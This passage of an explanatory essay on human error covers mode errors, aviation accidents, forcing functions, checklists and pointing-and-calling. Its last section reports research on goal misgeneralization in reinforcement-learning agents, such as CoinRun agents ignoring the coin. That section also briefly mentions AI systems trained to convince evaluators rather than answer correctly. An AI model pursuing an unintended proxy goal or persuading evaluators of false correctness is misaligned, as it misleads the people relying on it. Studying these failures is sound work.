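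Showing that the person had the old habit is therefore not enough. Suppose nine in ten drivers of the recalled cars had learned on conventional levers. If habit made no difference, about nine in ten of the drivers whose cars rolled away would have too. If the figure were instead 99 in 100, drivers with the old habit would have had accidents at eleven times the rate of the others, provided both groups parked equally often and in similar conditions. That would be good evidence of negative transfer, but nobody can calculate the ratio from a count of crashes alone.

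Repeated errors at one place also have more than one possible explanation. Reason reports that a few signals accounted for a very large share of the times British trains passed a red signal. He thinks this suggests that those signals were hard to see or badly placed, more than that certain drivers were prone to error. Drivers who were used to seeing a green light there could produce the same pattern. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether drivers new to the route passed the signal at red as often as those who knew it well.

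An action is better evidence of an old habit when the old routine predicts it and other causes do not. If an operator presses the one button out of ten that used to stop the machine, chance is a poor explanation. A pilot can roll only left or right, so a single roll in the wrong direction is weak evidence that earlier training caused it. In the Crossair case, investigators could have given pilots from both training systems the same displays in a simulator, without telling them how the flight ended, and compared their first movements. If the Soviet-trained pilots had made more errors, specifically in the direction that would be correct on the old display, the habit explanation would have been much stronger.

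## Mode errors in cockpits and software

A mode error is an action that would be right in one state of a device but is wrong in its current state. Drivers who got out of the recalled Jeeps with the engine running made this kind of error, since getting out would have been safe if the car had been in Park. The name comes from early text editors, in which the letter keys added words to the document in text mode but gave instructions to the program in command mode. Norman mentions an experimental editor in which trying to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and the normal means of undoing the damage.

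That writer had a sensible intention and pressed the right keys for it, but was wrong about the editor's mode. In a capture error, the person may understand the situation and still follow the wrong routine. A mode error also doesn't require a strong habit, since someone using an editor for the first time can type in the wrong mode. It requires a device that treats the same input differently in different modes. For this reason, *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, describes mode errors as breakdowns of the person and the machine together.

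Some slips could be either mode errors or capture errors. One person in Norman's collection tried to push back the carriage of a typewriter that had no movable carriage. Norman classifies this as a mode error because he thinks the person mistook the machine for the older kind. But after years of using the older kind, the person might have reached for the carriage at the end of a line out of habit, even knowing that this machine was different. If someone had asked just beforehand what kind of typewriter it was, a wrong answer would have suggested a mode error and a right answer a capture error, although the question might also have prevented the slip.

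### A held pedal and a pink screen

The obvious remedy is to remind people which mode they are in. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, compared two reminders in a simplified version of vi, a text editor with a reputation for mode errors. Twelve experienced vi users and twelve beginners moved through a text and inserted a string of letters after each of 75 words in capitals. Every few seconds another computer beeped, and they had to turn to it and click on a number, then return to the editor and work out which mode they had left it in.

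In one version, people pressed the "i" key to start inserting text and Escape to stop. In the other, they held down a foot pedal while inserting text. Everyone used both versions with an ordinary screen and with one that turned dark pink in text mode.

The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. It accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, while the screen accounted for 4 to 5 per cent. People also resumed editing faster after an interruption with the pedal, whereas the pink screen made no difference. The experienced users made more mode errors than the beginners on average, though the difference was not quite significant. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts can be less careful because they correct such errors easily.

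The researchers also tested whether the pedal helped only because it left the fingers free for typing. They gave 15 experienced users a second kind of pedal, which the users pressed once to enter text mode and again to leave it. The held pedal again produced fewer errors than the keyboard. The press-once pedal was no better than the keyboard on the stricter count, which ignored the extra presses of Escape that experienced users make to be sure of the mode, so using the foot was not enough to prevent errors.

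A person holding down a pedal can feel which mode they are in before typing anything, whereas they can look away from a coloured screen. The mode ends when they relax their foot, so they can't easily leave it on by accident. Shift differs from Caps Lock in the same way, and people rarely forget they are holding Shift and type a whole sentence in capitals. Sellen and colleagues think the benefit comes from the user's own effort to keep the mode active. It could also come just from feeling pressure, and they propose testing this with a device that presses on the arm in one mode.

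Sound can also reduce mode errors. In an earlier experiment by Monk, keystrokes made a different sound in each mode, and mode errors fell by a third. But the sound comes only after a keystroke, too late to prevent the first wrong key from taking effect.

### Automation that changes mode by itself

The mode in vi changes only when the user changes it, so anyone who remembers their last command knows the mode. An airliner's autopilot can also change mode without a command from the pilots. Pilots set targets, such as an altitude or a speed, and select a mode that determines how the aircraft will reach them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways to change altitude with the Boeing 737-300 system they studied.

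That system also changes mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. Suppose a pilot selects a fixed rate of climb that is too high for the engines to sustain. As the aircraft slows, the system switches to another mode, which protects the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The pilot may remember exactly what they selected and still be wrong about the current mode. To keep track, they have to notice a small message on a display or know the system well enough to predict the change.

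The same input can also have different effects a few seconds apart. Sarter and Woods describe a 1990 crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection also switched the autopilot to a mode that descends with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not expect the mode to change and so did not check. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

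Requiring pilots to hold a control offers little help here, because they use an autopilot so that they do not have to. Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, since pilots often need their eyes for other tasks.

### What pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking how and when the automation surprised them. The 135 who replied described these surprises, and 28 of their reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Because few pilots replied, and those who had been surprised had more reason to, the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

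They then watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft in a simulator. The crews soon mastered the basic procedures, but even in the last sessions they had trouble following mode changes.

In the main study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on questions about less usual situations:

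| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 included disconnecting the automatic throttle without a prompt |
| Which mode messages will appear during the takeoff run? | 5 named both of the main ones |
| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew |
| How do you leave the approach mode once it is following the runway's radio signals? | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |

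The first question matters because the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots and lets go, the engines will return to takeoff power. One of the four pilots who answered correctly thought disconnecting the automatic throttle was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

These results show gaps in knowledge more clearly than mode errors. A pilot who doesn't know what the throttle does below 64 knots has a faulty plan, which in Reason's terms leads to a mistake, not a slip. The pilots also only described what they would do in an abandoned takeoff, without having to do it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, separates three sources of trouble: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what it does, and failing to predict what comes next. The questions mostly tested understanding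 and prediction.

Some of the pilots' errors in the simulator were closer to everyday slips. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once but forgot to activate a mode that would use it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each. Experience seems to protect against this omission, although the comparison is rough with only six trainees.

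*Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's later review of about twenty years of research, lists poor feedback and inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes of mode errors. The problem has persisted in newer aircraft. Barshi, in an article that cites work from 2024, writes that people still struggle to supervise automation.

### Air Inter Flight 148

On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile. BAAA's *Crash of an Airbus A320-111 on Mt Sainte-Odile* records that 87 of the 96 people on board died. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the aircraft was 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon when it left 5,000 feet, and it descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the normal 800. Two miles further on, it struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, when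 it should have been at 4,300 feet.

The A320's autopilot could fly a descent at a chosen rate or a chosen angle, and pilots entered either one in the same window. Sarter and Woods note that a rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same on such a display. The pilot has to check a separate mode indication to tell them apart.

The flight's figures are consistent with the crew confusing a descent angle with a descent rate. The normal path descends 700 feet over two nautical miles (about 12,150 feet), an angle of 3.3 degrees. If the crew entered 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was set to follow a rate, they would have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

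This is probably what happened, but RVS reports that the French commission of investigation reached no definitive account of how the descent rate arose. In the conclusions quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the commission leaves open a failure of the autopilot's control panel and says that the design of the controls "could have contributed" to the accident.

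Even if the crew did confuse the modes, habit may not have been the reason. The captain had flown the A320 for only 162 hours and the copilot for 61, so they may not have known the panel well. The confusion would also explain only how the steep descent began. At 3,300 feet per minute, the descent left the crew about 43 seconds to notice it on their other instruments before impact.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

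A Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, killing three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in its report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway in clear weather. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot started a climb.

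The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the airspeed was correct at 137 knots, but it was falling quickly and the engines were still at idle. The crew recognised the danger at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft then struck the seawall in front of the runway.

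The pilot's thinking is less certain than the aircraft's behavior. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said the pilot had apparently forgotten that less than a minute earlier he had set the panel to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. He also wrongly believed that the automatic throttle would control the speed again after he had moved the levers. If it did not, he expected a protective feature to switch it back on before the aircraft became too slow. The 777 had such a feature, but it did not work in HOLD.

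The NTSB concluded that the pilot had switched off automatic speed control without meaning to. It named this as part of the probable cause, along with the crew's poor management of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late attempt to climb away. It also found that a mode error was more likely because the system was complex and Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had explained it inadequately.

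The pilot's first selection resembles a lapse, since he probably forgot the altitude he had set. His reliance on the throttle was partly a mistake, because he misunderstood what HOLD did. A more noticeable "HOLD" message might not have been enough, because he could have read it and still expected the protective feature to work. A warning that nothing was controlling the speed would have drawn his attention to the mode and corrected that belief.

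Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning one back on. With the autopilot already off, this would also have restored speed control by resetting the automatic throttle to hold 137 knots. But NTSB investigators found that the crew followed the practice only loosely and never had both flight directors off at the same time.

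## Forcing functions, checklists and pointing-and-calling

The Asiana pilots' practice with the flight directors could help only if someone remembered to do all of it. A forcing function removes the need to remember by blocking the next step until the person has done the required one. With a checklist, people stop before a critical point, such as takeoff or the first cut of an operation, and compare the state of things with the list. In pointing-and-calling, which began on Japan's railways, workers point at a signal or switch and say its state aloud as they look at it or reach for it.

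### Blocking the next step

A cash machine that returns the card before it pays out the money is the standard example of a forcing function. Customers won't leave without the cash they came for, so they take the card first. They don't have to remember anything or know why the machine works in this order. In Byrne and Davis's tracker game, moving the troublesome step ahead of the goal also eliminated the error. But the protection works only while the customer still wants something from the machine. Someone just checking a balance can read it on the screen and walk away without the card.

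The best outcome data come from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order a drug or a test for the wrong patient. *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians in New York to three versions of the ordering software. One group ordered as usual, another had to click to confirm the patient's identity, and the third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before continuing. The researchers counted cases in which someone cancelled an order within ten minutes and soon placed the same order for a different patient. An earlier check had shown that about three-quarters of such cases were wrong-patient orders.

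The click reduced the odds of such an event by 16 per cent, and the typing reduced them by 40 per cent. This count includes only errors that clinicians caught themselves, so it may not reflect what happened with uncaught errors. More than half of the errors remained with typing. Presumably some clinicians copied the initials from the wrong record without thinking about which patient they meant.

Norman explains that a confirmation box does little to prevent mistaken deletions. Someone who has chosen the wrong file will usually confirm, because they do want to delete a file and have not noticed that it is the wrong one. After hundreds of harmless confirmations, clicking the box becomes part of the routine of deleting, and people learn to do it without reading because the answer is always the same. The patient's initials are harder to type by reflex because they change from one patient to the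 next.

People also defeat forcing functions on purpose. Most new American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Norman recounts that many drivers had the system disconnected or left the belts permanently buckled, and Congress ended the requirement within the year. These drivers knew about the belt and did not want to wear it, so their behavior was not a slip. A forcing function works best for people who are willing to do a step but forget it.

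A forcing function can also stop someone who has a good reason to continue. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a computer block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57 per cent of the blocks, compared with 14 per cent of cases under the usual procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

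### Two surgical studies that disagree

Studies of surgical checklists have been much larger, and their results less consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff went through it before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating theatre. Deaths fell by almost half. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered 101 hospitals and found no significant change in deaths.

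Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order.

| Study | Operations without and with checklist | Deaths | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
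| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% → 1.0% | 19.9% → 11.5% |

The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had chosen to take part. Local teams trained the staff, and observers recorded what happened to each patient. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their checklist use, and researchers used administrative records to compare a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with one afterwards. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but no one observed how they used it.

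Ontario's patients also had less room for improvement because they were at lower risk from the start. Even in the 2009 study, deaths in the four richer hospitals fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to a very slight increase, but are hard to reconcile with a halving.

Neither study had a comparison group that went without a checklist over the same period, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected both results. The random order in Norway deals with much of this problem, and complications there fell considerably, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. A checklist that trained staff actually carry out therefore probably prevents complications, while telling hospitals to have one is less effective.

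A hospital can have a checklist and carry out little of it. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision checklist every time. The staff did not complete all 13 items in any of the operations, and on average they completed 4.

These studies are indirect evidence about slips, because they counted infections, bleeding and deaths, which a surgical team can prevent in several ways. The checklist reminds staff to give antibiotics on time, a step people forget. It also has them introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong, so some of the benefit may come from better communication.

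### "Fifteen, fifteen, green light"

Delta Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth on August 31, 1988, even though its crew had gone through the checklist item that should have prevented the accident. According to Dismukes, the Boeing 727 was in a long queue for takeoff, and the crew had shut down one engine to save fuel. When they were fourth in line, they restarted it and began their checklists. The controller then unexpectedly told them to pass the aircraft ahead and cleared them for takeoff 30 seconds later.

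The flight engineer, reading the checklist aloud, called out the item for the flaps and slats. The first officer quickly replied, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", meaning that both sets of flaps were at 15 degrees and a light showed the slats were out. The crew had set neither. A warning should have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but the system had a mechanical fault. The aircraft climbed briefly, stalled and crashed just beyond the runway, killing 12 passengers and two crew members.

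The first officer gave the answer that would have been right on a normal flight. He had presumably given it so often, just after seeing the flaps set, that the question alone was enough to prompt it. His words alone don't confirm this, since he might have looked at the gauge and seen what he expected to see. Either way, the crew were no longer comparing the aircraft with the list. The check had much the same weakness as a confirmation box, because the correct reply hardly ever changed.

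In all five accidents that Dismukes counts as involving an omitted step, neither the other pilot nor the associated checklist caught the omission. Flights on which a checklist caught unset flaps did not become accidents, so these cases do not show that checklists rarely work. In several other accidents, distracted or overloaded pilots forgot to start the checklist or to return to it after an interruption.

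Dismukes suggests that repeated success makes pilots check less carefully. Pilots know that leaving out certain steps could kill them, but after thousands of flights on which those steps were always done, the danger may no longer feel real. They then have less reason to watch closely during a procedure that seems to run by itself.

### The experiment behind 2.38 and 0.38

The first officer had called out the state of the flaps, but nothing in the procedure made sure he looked at them. Pointing-and-calling makes looking part of the procedure. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches workers to look at the object, point at it with an outstretched arm and name it. They then raise the hand to the ear while considering whether the object is as it should be, and bring the hand down towards it with a call of "Yoshi!" ("good").

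The ministry's training material includes the results that made the method famous. People pressed the wrong button 2.38 times in 100 when they neither pointed nor called, 1.0 times when they only called, 0.75 times when they only pointed and 0.38 times when they did both. The material credits these results to the Railway Technical Research Institute and dates them to 1994. Many English-language outlets repeat the figures, including Flight Safety Australia (2018), which describes the fall in errors as almost 85 per cent.

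They almost certainly come from an experiment that Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto published two years later, *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (1996), which had the same four conditions and also counted wrong button presses. *How can psychology contribute to safety?* (Haga, 2017) describes the task. Coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants had to press the button for each colour as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers randomly assigned participants to point and call, only point, only call, or just press.

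People who pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than each of the other groups. Pointing alone also reduced errors. Flight Safety Australia states that calling alone reduced errors significantly too, but according to Haga, that difference was not statistically significant.

Calling alone left 42 per cent of the errors, and pointing alone left 32 per cent. If the two worked independently, doing both would leave about 13 per cent, close to the 16 per cent in the experiment. So there is no sign that combining them reduces errors by more than their separate effects would.

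This experiment is sound, but it addresses a narrow question. The colours came in random order, so participants had no practised sequence that could make them miss a changed step. They pressed the wrong button because they confused two newly learned responses in a hurry, not because they fell back on an old routine. They also knew that accuracy mattered and had nothing else to do. These conditions are very different from those of a train driver approaching, for the thousandth time, a signal that is nearly always green.

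In a second experiment from the same paper, *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*, Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) tested errors closer to capture errors, in which an inappropriate visual signal set off a response. They report that pointing and calling reduced these as well. They also describe the first known test, from 1965, in which people responded to five signals in random order and made fewer errors when they pointed and called.

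### What pointing does

Shinohara and colleagues tested whether pointing-and-calling helps people control what they do next, in addition to helping them see. Twenty people judged pairs of digits under one of three rules, and a cue just before each pair indicated which rule to use. The rule kept changing in some sessions and stayed the same in others. In some conditions, participants pointed at the cue and called it out.

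When the rule kept changing, people responded faster after pointing and calling, without losing accuracy or finding the task more demanding. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that the method supports supervisory attention, which in Norman and Shallice's theory holds back habits, so they expect it to prevent action slips.

However, the experiment did not show that pointing and calling reduced slips. Participants gave only 199 wrong answers in almost 8,000, which left little room for improvement. Pointing and calling also changed how long they spent preparing, so their faster responses do not mean they finished each trial sooner. The rules were new to everyone, so none had the advantage of long practice.

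A simpler explanation of the benefit is that pointing helps direct the eyes. In Haga's *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (2007), 20 students saw a triangle or a square to one side of a screen and then another shape in the middle, and clicked if the two matched. Half of them pointed at every shape, without speaking. Their eyes reached the shape at the side on 95.7 per cent of trials, compared with 75.2 per cent for the students who did not point. They also looked at it for longer, 0.45 seconds against 0.37.

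On the last trial, the shape at the side was a triangle with a gap at its tip. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who didn't point. Ten people in each group are too few to rule out a benefit. But pointing had drawn the students' eyes to the shapes on nearly every trial, and most of those who pointed still missed the gap. A bus driver could point at a height sign and still not connect it with the vehicle he was driving.

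In other tests, the benefit depended on the task. *Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names during rapid search?* (Mitobe and Higuchi, 2016) tested 16 people looking for a drug name among four, and pointing reduced errors only when the display contained a single similar name. *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響* (Kajita, 2017), an undergraduate thesis on time pressure, found that pointing and calling still prevented errors when people had to hurry, but did not help them remember what they had checked. Part of the task was searching for items, which pointing may simply have made easier. A follow-up experiment suggested that people in a hurry shortened the movements and paid little attention to the pointing itself.

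The lack of a memory benefit matters for delayed intentions. Takahashi and Haga's *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* relays a criticism that the early experiments covered pointing at a control but not pointing at the written instruction beforehand. Someone who points at an instruction still has to remember it until they reach the control, and an old routine can take over on the way.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

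Few researchers have tested pointing-and-calling during real work, and Sudo and Kiyohara (2020) knew of no such study before their own, *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*. They followed 30 workers at a Japanese drug factory through ten days of normal practice and then ten days of pointing and calling three times as often. On 100-point scales, tiredness rose by 2.4 points in the arms and 2.9 in the eyes, and mental fatigue rose by 3.9.

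The workers made no recorded errors in either period, which is unsurprising in such a short time. The site normally reports about 17 accidents, incidents and near misses a year, or one or two in 20 working days. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether more pointing prevents errors. It is also uncertain whether the extra pointing caused the rise in fatigue, because everyone did it in the second period and there was no comparison group.

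Conductors on New York's subway have pointed and called since 1996. Before opening the doors, they must point at a striped board on the platform to confirm that the train has stopped in the right place. A spokeswoman told *Atlas Obscura* in 2017 that trains stopped in the wrong place 57 per cent less often within two years. This is the agency's own before-and-after figure, and new training or closer supervision could have contributed to the drop.

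Workers also skip the gesture. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, spent a working day on a building site in Osaka, watched 70 tasks that called for pointing and calling, and never saw anyone do it. In a simulation by Matsushita and Kobayashi, in *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, 27 nurses carried out between 20 and 70 per cent of the required safety checks when preparing injections, and fewer when they had several tasks at once. So people may skip checks under the same conditions that make slips likely.

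*Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* (Shigemori, Sato and Masuda, 2012) describes training software meant to persuade railway staff of the value of pointing-and-calling by letting them experience how it prevents errors. Staff were more convinced afterwards, but the study measured their opinions, not their errors.

Another response is to combine several measures, which may protect people better but makes it harder to learn which ones work. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes simulated chemotherapy sessions in which nurses made fewer mistakes in programming infusion pumps when they spoke the steps aloud and worked in no-interruption zones with motion-activated indicators. It is unclear how much speaking aloud contributed.

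### Which defence has the better evidence

Of these studies, only the wrong-patient trial assigned people at random, took place during real work and counted the errors themselves. The Norwegian checklist trial randomly assigned real patients' care but counted complications instead of errors. The railway experiment used random assignment and counted errors, but its task was pressing coloured buttons. The case for forcing functions is therefore the strongest, at least where a designer can identify the required step in advance. There is good evidence that checklists prevent harm in surgery, but weaker evidence that they prevent slips. Pointing-and-calling reduces some laboratory errors, and its value against old habits at work is plausible but largely untested.

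Capture errors are hard for all three methods to prevent, because the required step often differs from the usual one only on that occasion. A cash machine can always withhold the money until the customer takes the card, because every customer has a card to collect. A car could stop its driver from passing the junction before buying fish only if the driver had entered that errand beforehand. A standard checklist has the same gap because it lists what people normally need to do. If a controller changes a heading from 300 to 330 degrees, a checklist item that only confirms that a heading has been set will not catch a display still showing 300. The crew would have to write down the new heading when they hear it and compare the display with that note.

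## Goal misgeneralization in trained AI systems

AI training has a gap like the one in a standard checklist. Developers can reward the right behaviour in every training situation and still not know what the system will do in a new one.

Training produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A thermostat's policy is simple enough to write down, for example "below 19 degrees, turn on the heating". In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes an input such as the image on a game screen and selects a move. Training adjusts the network's connections so that moves that led to reward become more likely. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is hard to work out from the connections.

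A capability failure occurs when a system does badly in a new situation because its skills break down there. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order, it moved skilfully around the obstacles and followed that bot, losing more and more points, whereas an agent that stood still would have scored about zero.

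The reward in this experiment was correct, since the agent gained points only for the right order. If designers reward the wrong thing, the problem is goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of feedback that made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Goal misgeneralization also needs different remedies from capability failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would probably reduce its capability failures, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, they could help it achieve that goal.

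### When a wrong goal can survive training

Public discussion of goal misgeneralization goes back at least to 2016. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Mikulik (2019) were perhaps the first to distinguish it explicitly from capability failure, and two groups of researchers later defined it more precisely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They originally called the problem "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the present name from Shah and colleagues.

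In their definition, R is the reward that the designers use in training, and R′ is a different reward that the agent appears to be maximizing in a new situation. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of R because it is capably pursuing R′. This requires two conditions:

- Training is varied enough to give the agent skills that survive the change. Otherwise the agent may just memorize a series of moves that works nowhere else.
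- R′ goes together with R during training but comes apart from it in the new situation.

These conditions make goal misgeneralization possible but do not guarantee it. An agent is more likely to learn R′ if R′ depends on simpler features than R or provides reward more often.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses a strict form of the second condition, in which R and R′ have exactly the same best policies in every training situation. An agent that pursues R′ perfectly during training is therefore also optimal under R, so it is impossible to tell from training scores which of the two it is pursuing.

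Training conditions don't have to match later conditions perfectly to prevent this kind of error. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It was trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned it points. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had met situations without monsters and did not make this error.

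It is harder to say when a policy is pursuing a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent was trying to earn some reward, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p(path) = sum over possible rewards of (prior weight of the reward × probability of the path if the agent pursues it)

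Langosco and colleagues could calculate this for every possible goal square in a small grid. For an agent that went to where the goal used to be, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999. For an agent that had memorized one route and wandered when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

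Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems that do not learn by reinforcement. It must be possible to view the behaviour as performing some task well, but the system need not represent a goal internally or want anything. The system must also be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, which means roughly that it would succeed after a little extra tuning. If an agent runs past a coin because it cannot recognize coins in unfamiliar places, Langosco and colleagues would still count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure if the agent could not quickly learn to recognize them.

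### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

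The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who looked only at the success rate might have thought the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

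Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. Agents of this kind can therefore easily learn to seek a moved coin, but the original agent's training did not require it to. The result shows that a correct reward and a high training score do not guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal.

It is less clear what the agent did learn, because "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all describe successful behaviour in training. Moving the coin ruled out the first description. To separate the other two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

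"Move right" therefore describes the agent's movements better than "reach the wall", but not the whole system. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, and they were about the same with or without a visible coin. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

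Even for the actor, "move right" could describe either a goal of getting as far right as possible or just a tendency to press the right-hand button unless something is in the way. The agent was trained with a form of model-free learning, which did not require it to predict where its moves would lead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is still no established way to reliably attribute goals to such systems, and argues that researchers need to examine the systems' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

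Sometimes training does not settle which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was an error depends on whether the designers meant it to seek yellow things or lines.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 combinations, including colours and shapes it had never seen. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

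probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two objects' scores differ by 1, for example, the agent should choose the higher-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the others, although the training had not required the agents to be this consistent.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Which feature an agent relies on evidently depends on the network and the task. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after training on a new target. If the two targets were the same colour, for example, the agent learned a much weaker preference for the new target's shape than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite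 different preferences.

The obvious remedy is to train on situations that separate the intended goal from its substitutes, but designers may not know which situations those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success with a method that finds them automatically by looking for high regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent earns there. Suppose the agent earns 2 in a level where it could have earned 10, and 0 in a level where no reward is possible. The regret is 8 in the first level and 0 in the second, so the method trains the agent on the first. A method that looked only for low rewards would choose the second, where the agent can't improve.

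### A model that always answers A

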